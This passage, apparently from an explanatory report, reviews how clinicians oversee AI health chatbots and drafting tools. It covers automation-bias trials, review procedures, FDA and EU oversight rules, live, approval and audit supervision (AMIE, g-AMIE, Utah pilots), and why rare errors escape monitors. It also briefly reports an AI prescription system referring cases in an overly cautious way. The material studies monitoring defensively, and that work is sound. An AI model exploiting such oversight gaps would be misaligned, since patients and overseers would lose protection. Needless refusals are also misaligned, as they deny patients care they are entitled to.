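The trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared 60 physicians with and without a language model,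 but all of them had also been trained first.

Training might also need to be more specific. The course that improved intelligence analysts' ability to recognize AI-generated images covered the same task the researchers tested. A doctor can learn how a language model works and still not know which warning a particular draft has left out. Doctors could also get help while they are making a decision. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they were shown signals of how reliable each recommendation was.

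#### Students and experts

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. After using the chatbot, 65 students were more accurate, 26 were less accurate and 94 had not changed.

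Accuracy rose overall, and students who had done badly at first gained the most. Some of their gain may be regression to the mean, because people with unusually low first scores tend to do better on a second attempt anyway.

Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the students who stayed the same did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings don't quite establish this, since a student who swapped a right diagnosis for a wrong one because of the chatbot was correct to call it influential. To test the inference, the researchers would have had to ask students whether the change was an improvement. Still, 26 students replaced a better ranking with a worse one soon after a lecture on AI's limitations, so the lecture was not enough for them.

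Clinical experience seems to help, at least with images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
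|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost identically, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have known which of its radiologists could catch an error. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half the mammograms with a false suggestion. Assigning a mammogram to a category is quite different from reviewing a written reply, and the drop in accuracy might be smaller for written advice because the doctor can weigh the reasons as well as the verdict.

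### What careful review costs

Careful review uses up some of the time a draft is supposed to save. Suppose a doctor takes two minutes to read the message and record and decide what to do, and one minute to type the reply. A perfect draft can save only the minute of typing, so a doctor who finishes in one minute has skipped some of the reading or deciding.

In pilots in real clinics, AI drafts have saved little or no time. The systematic review of drafting tools covered 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems. In one pilot with 162 clinicians, the average clinician used 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies. Every study that compared lengths found AI replies considerably longer than human ones. A larger 2026 review, *A scoping review of studies on secure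 messaging through patient portals*, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also reports low use and inconsistent time savings.

Clinicians in some pilots nevertheless reported less mental effort and exhaustion. This could be a benefit, because editing a draft may be less tiring than writing one from scratch, but it could also mean that they were checking the drafts less.

These pilots also make it harder to apply Biro and colleagues' results to ordinary practice. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, whereas in the simulation at least 35% of physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. In practice, clinicians often ignore the draft, which protects patients from its errors, but nobody knows whether the drafts they ignore are the dangerous ones or just the ones that sound wrong.

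#### The Dartmouth analysis

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much editing AI drafts would need. Clinicians wrote the replies in the study's 146,000 conversations, although Dartmouth's press release describes the work as an analysis of conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models for live messages. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations and tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

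For each test message, the researchers had a language model write a draft and compared it with a clinician's reply. A second model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counted as something the clinician would have to add, and draft content that matched nothing in the reply counted as something to delete. They combined the two into a score from 0, where the clinician would have to replace everything, to 1, where no edits would be necessary.

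The best commercial model that Seegmiller and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the elements of a good reply. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but only 20% of each draft was worth keeping. It scored 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

The researchers also tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another, and it scored 0.24. Clinicians differ in what they would write, so most of the predicted editing doesn't reflect errors, and even a perfectly safe draft could score 0.24. The researchers didn't time anyone, so 26% less editing may not mean 26% less work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the press release that a draft would help substantially only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. A draft that leaves 74% of the editing falls far short of that, though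 newer models may do better.

### A review procedure

None of these studies tested a complete procedure for reviewing AI output. The four steps below are based mainly on where the errors occurred, and there is limited evidence that each step would catch more errors.

#### 1. Form a view first

Before opening the draft, the clinician reads the patient's message and decides what the problem might be, how urgent it is and what else they need to know. This should reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed.

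In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Of 70 US physicians, some saw a GPT-4 system's analysis of a case first, and others gave theirs first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

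This is weaker evidence against forming a view first than it appears. The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, or better, so anchoring on its answer usually helped. Forming a view first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers did not plant errors to test that. Nor does it protect physicians completely. After seeing the AI's analysis, those in the AI-second group made worse decisions about diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases (8%) and better ones in 52.

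The trial also gives doctors a good reason to keep that first view out of the chat, since they learn very little when the AI repeats a diagnosis they gave it. When physicians entered their three diagnoses before the AI gave its analysis, all three were also in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

#### 2. Check the urgency

Next, the clinician asks whether anything in the patient's message calls for care today, and whether the draft says so. Good evidence shows that drafts can miss this. Two of the four errors in Biro and colleagues' study involved failing to recognize an emergency, and most of GPT-4's mistakes in the 2024 cancer study involved this kind of clinical judgement.

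None of these experiments tested whether a separate check for urgency helps reviewers catch more errors. It is still worth a few seconds, because it doesn't require rereading the whole draft and missing an emergency can do far more harm than a poor explanation. The clinician should check the patient's own words, because a calm draft about stomach viruses might not mention that the child is also unusually thirsty.

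#### 3. Look for what is missing

The clinician then compares the draft with what they would have expected, starting with questions. In the Dartmouth test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medicines in 30%, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2% and 5%. These models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. The models often answered when a clinician would have asked something first. Some of the clinicians wrote their replies using a list of such elements as a guide, so doctors in a hurry may ask fewer questions than these figures suggest.

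This is strong evidence that drafts leave out questions, but not that looking for the missing questions works. A checklist might help by giving the reviewer something to compare the draft with. But the clinicians in the Dartmouth study disagreed about what belonged in a reply. They agreed very little on when to include a backup plan, such as whom to call if symptoms get worse, and some felt that such plans burden patients more than they help. A checklist that required one every time would produce many false alarms, and doctors might start ticking the box without thinking.

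#### 4. Check against the record

Finally, the clinician compares the names of medicines, doses, allergies, test results and dates in the draft with the patient's record, and checks advice that changes over time, such as a vaccination schedule, against a current guideline. This step requires the least judgement and could have caught the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice in Biro and colleagues' test.

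The evidence for it is also indirect. Reviewers of drafting tools often report that the AI has a limited grasp of the patient's context, so discrepancies with the record are likely. But people may not use the right information even when they have it. In Ahmed and colleagues' second experiment, lay users had the original discharge instructions on the same screen, yet they trusted the altered versions almost as much as the faithful ones. A clinician will probably catch more by checking each item in turn than by keeping the record open and glancing at it.

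Applying all four steps to every message would probably take as long as writing the reply. Messages about appointments need little of this checking. Drafting tools are less reliable on clinically complex questions, according to the systematic review, so messages about symptoms or changes of medicine warrant all four steps. If a draft rests on the wrong diagnosis, writing a new reply from scratch is safer than editing the draft, because editing keeps the doctor close to the framing in the draft.

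### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether the software behind it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance titled *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria:

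1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

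The FDA issued the current version of the guidance on 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out for companies how the agency intends to apply the law.

One change concerns software that gives a single answer. Such software fails the third criterion because the FDA considers a specific directive more than a recommendation. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics could qualify if a clinician considers the recommendation.

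Urgency can still bring software under FDA regulation. The FDA would not enforce the rules against certain programs that predict a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now considers urgency as part of whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a decision, since they may not be able to when the decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical", so it is unclear how the guidance applies to cases like the vomiting child, whose message looks routine until someone recognizes the ketoacidosis.

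To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that companies state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, as National Law Review reports. The software should show relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. Knowing what is unknown is probably most useful to a reviewer, because a note that nobody has measured the child's blood sugar could prompt the right question in a way that a description of the algorithm's development would not.

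The fourth criterion's weakness is that it concerns what the software is meant to make possible and sets no minimum for how many errors clinicians must catch. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation had the patients' messages and could edit every draft, yet most of them missed each error.

Clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation may still not notice when it is wrong. In an older study of AI for medical images, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when the AI's predictions were systematically biased. With explanations added, it was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This is only indirect evidence about the exemption, which doesn't cover software that analyses images, and an explanation in words might be easier to check.

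The exemption also applies only to software for health professionals. A program that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient fails the third criterion, and the FDA's other digital health policies determine whether and how the agency regulates it.

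## Supervising whole conversations

A clinician who supervises a health chatbot can watch each conversation live, approve the chatbot's advice before the patient receives it, or audit a sample of finished conversations. Watching live takes the most time and auditing the least, but an auditor finds a failure only after it has reached the patient. There is little evidence yet that any of these arrangements makes the advice safer.

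| | Watching live | Approving afterwards | Auditing a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor sees | The conversation as it happens, with a chance to question the patient | The transcript, the system's notes and its draft advice | Some transcripts, and what happened to those patients if someone looks it up |
| Clinician time | The whole of every conversation | A review of every case | A review of some cases |
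| What reaches the patient first | Each reply, until the supervisor steps in | The system's questions, and any advice that slips into them | Everything |

### Watching live

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested live supervision of AMIE, an experimental Google chatbot, with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

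Seven physicians shared the supervision. One of them watched each conversation through screen sharing on a video call, with their own camera and microphone off. They were to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- They were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- They saw potential for clinical harm.
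- The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the supervisor stayed on the call for a debrief to answer concerns and correct any errors they had noticed.

The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations, but commented on three. In one, a supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient had none of them. In another, a supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a supervisor corrected AMIE for describing an operation as upcoming when the patient had already had it. The first two comments seem to have filled gaps in what AMIE had asked or explained, so a doctor watching live can apparently notice at least some omissions.

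This arrangement used two doctors per patient, one to watch the chat and one to hold the appointment. Supervisors also had to help some patients set up the call, and older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly or had complicated histories. The patient's own doctor was meant to read the transcript before the appointment, which could have been a second check, but in 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned, they said they hadn't had the chance to read it.

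Supervisors can also review a chatbot's replies shortly after it sends them. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. One doctor could probably follow several conversations at once this way. A patient might act on a bad reply before the doctor reviews it, but few primary care problems become dangerous in 15 minutes.

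### Why no stops doesn't mean no errors

Physicians who later examined the AMIE conversations did find problems. Eight weeks after the appointments, a panel used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. That diagnosis was missing from AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 10 of the 98 cases where the patient had kept the appointment. Other physicians judged that AMIE had asked inadequately about family history in four cases, past illnesses in two and medicines in one. They also rated two of AMIE's treatment plans unfavourably for safety, compared with none of the doctors' plans. AMIE's plans could not have harmed anyone in the study, because neither patients nor doctors saw them.

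A missing diagnosis isn't always a mistake, because AMIE couldn't examine anyone or order tests, and a supervisor watching the chat couldn't know what a scan would show weeks later. But other features of the study could hide errors. Three physicians rated each case and the researchers used the middle rating, so a concern that only one physician raised disappeared from the results. The final diagnosis also sometimes came from a doctor who had read AMIE's suggestions, which may have made those suggestions look more accurate than they were.

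The number of stops is a much narrower measure than the number of errors. A supervisor who noticed a wrong date had no reason to interrupt, since the debrief was minutes away, and one who missed a dangerous omission would not have interrupted either.

Even for estimating how often a conversation needs stopping, 100 conversations is a small sample. If 2.95% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be (1 − 0.0295)¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero stops is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. At a rate of 2.95%, about 43 of them would have involved a conversation that needed stopping.

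This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. To show that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 needs stopping, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

The upper bound for AMIE should be higher than 3% for two reasons. First, the researchers switched to a faster version of the underlying model after 50 conversations because the chatbot had become slow. The version that finished the study therefore had only about 50 conversations without a stop, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. Second, the 3% figure depends on supervisors recognizing every conversation that needs stopping. If they recognized only half, up to 6% of all 100 conversations could have needed it. If they recognized a third, the share of flawed drafts that physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' simulation, the figure would be about 9%.

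The patients were also at lower risk than the public. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. The study therefore couldn't test whether AMIE would recognize an emergency, or whether a supervisor would notice if it didn't. Patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

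### Approving advice afterwards

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tried to avoid the need for live supervision by separating the interview from the advice. Their version of AMIE, called g-AMIE, asks the patient questions but isn't allowed to give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI component checks each reply for advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient, which a physician reviews when they have time.

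The review screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The transcript matters because the note can be wrong. In one case g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note, then used the absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. A physician who read only the note would have found this reasoning sound.

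The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios played by actors. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed the results, and other physicians then rated the notes and messages before and after editing. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced doctors interviewed the same actors under the same rules. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted an interview.

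The supervising physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took them about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full text consultations in an earlier study. The saving over an ordinary appointment might be smaller, since talking is usually faster than typing.

The edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), made it worse in 13 (21.7%) and left it about the same in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that they more often harmed the diagnosis than improved it. The raters also judged that the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

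g-AMIE's diagnoses left little room for improvement. By an automated measure, its first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, and the correct one was on its list in 91.7%. Edits improved the diagnosis more often when a person had done the interview, partly because those diagnoses started out worse. Vedadi and colleagues also note that the reviewers had no training in the task, and that they and the raters may have disagreed about what a note is for. Some of the 13 "worse" diagnoses may therefore reflect disagreement between doctors.

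Holding back the advice did not prevent every failure from reaching the patient. Raters thought g-AMIE had given some individual advice during six of the 60 interviews, though no case was clear-cut. One example was a harmless suggestion to keep a more detailed blood pressure log. Missing questions are a more serious problem. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed. Good doctors don't ask about every one, but a reviewer who notices that an important question is missing can't find the answer in the transcript. Some reviewers said they wanted to contact the patient directly, which the screen didn't allow.

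### When the system is more accurate than its supervisor

A doctor who diagnoses less accurately than an AI system can still improve its results by supervising it, if their interventions correct more answers than they make wrong.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and its supervisor, like Checker A in the earlier example, flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The supervisor flags six of the ten wrong diagnoses and 18 of the 90 right ones, and replaces every flagged diagnosis with their own. If they correct three of the six wrong diagnoses but get more than three of the 18 right ones wrong, fewer diagnoses will be right than before.

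The outcome would be better if a flag led to a question for the patient, a test or a second doctor's opinion. The 18 false alarms would take time, but most of those patients would keep the right diagnosis. Supervisors who are less accurate than the system should therefore be able to do more than overwrite its answer. This is a good argument for giving g-AMIE's review screen a way to contact the patient.

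Supervisors may also be better than the system at particular parts of the job. In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits tended to make the choice of tests worse but improved the plans for follow-up, and physicians reliably corrected details the system made up. In the Boston clinic, raters found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. A doctor may know which tests the clinic can do this week, or that the patient can't get to a hospital 50 miles away. It would make sense to have supervisors focus on these parts of the job and change a diagnosis only when they can give a specific reason.

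Some people want a doctor to approve the advice so that someone is accountable for it. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE partly for this purpose, because diagnosis and treatment are regulated and a licensed professional has to take responsibility for them. Accountability can help a patient who has been harmed and wants an explanation or compensation, but it doesn't show that the approved advice is safer. Raters judged the overall quality of the g-AMIE consultations to be poor or worse in 20% of scenarios, even after a doctor had approved the advice.

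### How much an audit can find

Auditors can find a rare failure only if they read enough conversations. If a share *p* of conversations contains a certain failure, a random sample of *n* includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| How common the failure is | 100 read | 300 read | 1,000 read | 3,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
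| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

These are the chances that the sample contains the failure, but the auditor still has to notice it. If auditors notice a third of the failures they read, the chance of finding one that occurs in 1 in 100 conversations by reading 300 falls from 95% to 63%.

Auditing a fixed percentage of conversations has a similar limit. Suppose a service has 5,000 conversations a month, ten of which are dangerous, and auditors read a random 10%. On average, they would read one dangerous conversation, and about a third of the time they would read none. The audit does not protect the other nine or ten patients unless it leads to a change in the system before they act on the advice.

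Auditors could find more failures by choosing conversations that mention chest pain, end in a complaint or trigger an automated monitor. But those conversations wouldn't show how common failures are overall, so part of the sample should be random. Auditors can also learn what happened to the patient later, which nobody watching live can know. The panel in the Boston study found the ten missing diagnoses this way.

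### Staged review in Utah

Utah is testing a move from approval to auditing. Under an agreement with the state, the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The system asks patients about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in their health, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or handle controlled substances.

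Published accounts disagree about the stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. Fortune (2026) reports that this applies to the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which could be many more. For the second stage, Fortune describes a random check of 10% of cases, while Healthesystems describes a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. A review of 1,000 decisions would have an 86% chance of including at least one instance of a 1-in-500 failure, but a review of 100 of them would have only an 18% chance.

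After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of them considered the renewal appropriate.

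The rise in agreement from 91% to 97% is weak evidence that few errors were missed. The second physician saw only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so their review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the AI and the first physician both overlooked a dangerous interaction, no one reviewed the case again. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

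Physicians thought 31% of the AI's referrals for clinical reasons were overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, but simply changing the threshold would also let through more unsafe ones.

A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion then moves to monthly random samples. The first pass mark allows up to four disagreements, and a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about one time in eight. A physician who approved everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement, so the tests depend on physicians reviewing carefully. The state could check this by planting errors among the requests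 and counting how many the physicians catch.

The physicians may also lack relevant information. Doctronic checks a photograph of the prescription label and a national prescription database, but otherwise relies heavily on what patients say. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing medical record. Without that record, a reviewer might not learn about an abnormal kidney test that the patient forgot to mention.

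In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That will no longer be true once the pilot moves to having physicians review only a sample. Meanwhile, Nolla and August AI have joined Doctronic and Legion in the programme, bringing it to four companies, and two large health systems have also joined, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

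### Harm that leaves no record

Auditors need records of conversations, but usually only the company and the user have them for consumer chatbots, which about a third of US adults now use for health information. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limited access hides harm from everyone who could respond to it.

Doctors record their advice in the patient's chart, a harmful drug can lead to an adverse-event report, and regulators can examine a misleading advertisement. When a chatbot gives bad advice, however, no record exists outside the company's platform. The user may not complain either, because someone wrongly reassured about a symptom may never connect the conversation with a late diagnosis months later.

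The man with bromide poisoning is their main example, because his doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment. If he hadn't mentioned it, his chart would have shown bromide poisoning with no link to AI. Databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that some kinds of harm are unlikely to ever appear in them.

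The argument has limits. Many users can reopen an old conversation and show it to their doctor, and doctors could start asking about chatbots when they ask about medicines and supplements. A reporting system would also not reveal how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody would know how many harms went unreported. But it could reveal a pattern, such as ten patients in different cities who all followed the same bad advice about a salt substitute.

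DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, companies to report harmful exchanges the way drug companies report side effects, and independent researchers to have access to the systems. They acknowledge that this would expose sensitive information and need careful limits on who can see what.

Utah's agreement already includes some of these measures. Doctronic must log every decision, tell patients how to complain to the state, send monthly reports with a random sample of cases, and report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is encouraging, but some harms could go unreported because a hospital treating a patient for a drug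 interaction might not know that an AI system had renewed the prescription, and so wouldn't tell Doctronic.

### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the people doing so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
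- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organizations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A health tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. This covers most software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also high-risk. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use normally falls outside these categories, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

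The Act originally applied these requirements to emergency triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Live supervision like Boston's fits Article 14 well, since the physician could stop the conversation at any time. Approval afterwards also lets a physician override the advice. Checking only monthly samples would be harder to reconcile with the article, because nobody could override an answer before the patient received it. Like the FDA's criterion on independent review, Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

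## Detecting errors when they are rare

As a health chatbot gets more accurate, the people who check it may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. This could happen because people miss things more often when they are rare, lose attention during long monitoring sessions, and stop checking a machine that has been reliable. The evidence comes mostly from studies of X-rays, radar and flight simulators, so it is uncertain how strongly each effect applies to reading health advice.

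### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

The same thing seems to happen to specialists at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed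 in daily work.

The radiologists also knew that the session was a study and that a false alarm would not send a real woman for more tests, so they may have flagged doubtful scans more freely than in daily work. Their false-alarm rate was higher in the session (27%) than in daily work (20%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Their threshold (c) was −0.28 in the session and 0.16 in daily work. Discrimination (d′) was about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in daily work, but with only 50 cancers, this difference could be due to chance.

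*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published.

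The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect when people sort items into categories, and they start to count borderline items as the rare kind. A doctor who hardly ever sees a dangerous draft might similarly begin to flag drafts that are only clumsy.

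This makes it hard to predict how the rarity of errors will affect reviewers of health advice. Deciding whether an answer is safe is more like sorting than searching a picture, and reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. The effect could therefore be weaker for them than for people searching baggage scans. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback on most of their scans either, and they still missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

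Some laboratory misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search pictures for tools and let half of them take back their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools if they couldn't change their answers and 10% if they could. They had often seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. A doctor who spends two minutes on a draft is less likely to make this kind of mistake, though a short delay before a message goes out, so the doctor can take it back, would be little trouble. Rarity also doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy.

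A particular kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer might similarly stay alert to wrong doses, which turn up every week, but overlook a missing drug interaction warning, an error that turns up once a year.

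### Long watches

Attention also declines over time, even when targets don't become rarer. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study this problem in radar operators. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

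The clock task was monotonous, and a double step was gone as soon as it happened. The task resembles watching live chats more than reviewing drafts, because a reviewer can reread a draft. A supervisor who watches an elderly patient type slowly for an hour may well miss the one reply that contains a serious error. A doctor who reviews drafts all afternoon can get tired too, but the clock experiment doesn't show how many more errors they would miss as a result.

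### Reliable machines

In the experiments on rare targets and long watches, people did the whole search themselves. People who supervise a machine can also stop looking because they expect the machine to find the problem, which researchers call complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people detected an automated system's failures in a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it. The system's reliability either stayed constant or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one.

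Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail from 24 participants. The system caught 87.5% of faults when its reliability was high and 56.25% when it was low. People whose system varied in reliability were soon detecting more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose system had constant reliability detected a low proportion until the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. They then detected more faults, but still fewer than the other group. All the participants knew from the start that the system was not completely reliable.

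Surprisingly, people with a consistently good system did no worse at detecting errors than people with a consistently poor one. Steady performance, good or poor, seems to have made them complacent. However, each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Also, neither system was close to the 99% accuracy that a good health tool might achieve.

Complacency also depended on having other tasks. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very well, and changes in reliability made no difference. Doctors who check AI drafts between appointments have many other tasks, so they may be prone to the same complacency.

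### What this means for language models

An experiment could test these effects directly by giving groups of doctors or patients the same health chatbot with different error rates, such as 1%, 10% and 30%, and comparing the groups' hit rates. No such experiment seems to have been published. Blanchard and colleagues list some studies that varied sources, disclaimers or descriptions of where the AI tends to fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) is about how errors affect people's reliance on AI, which is related to, but not the same as, how many errors they catch.

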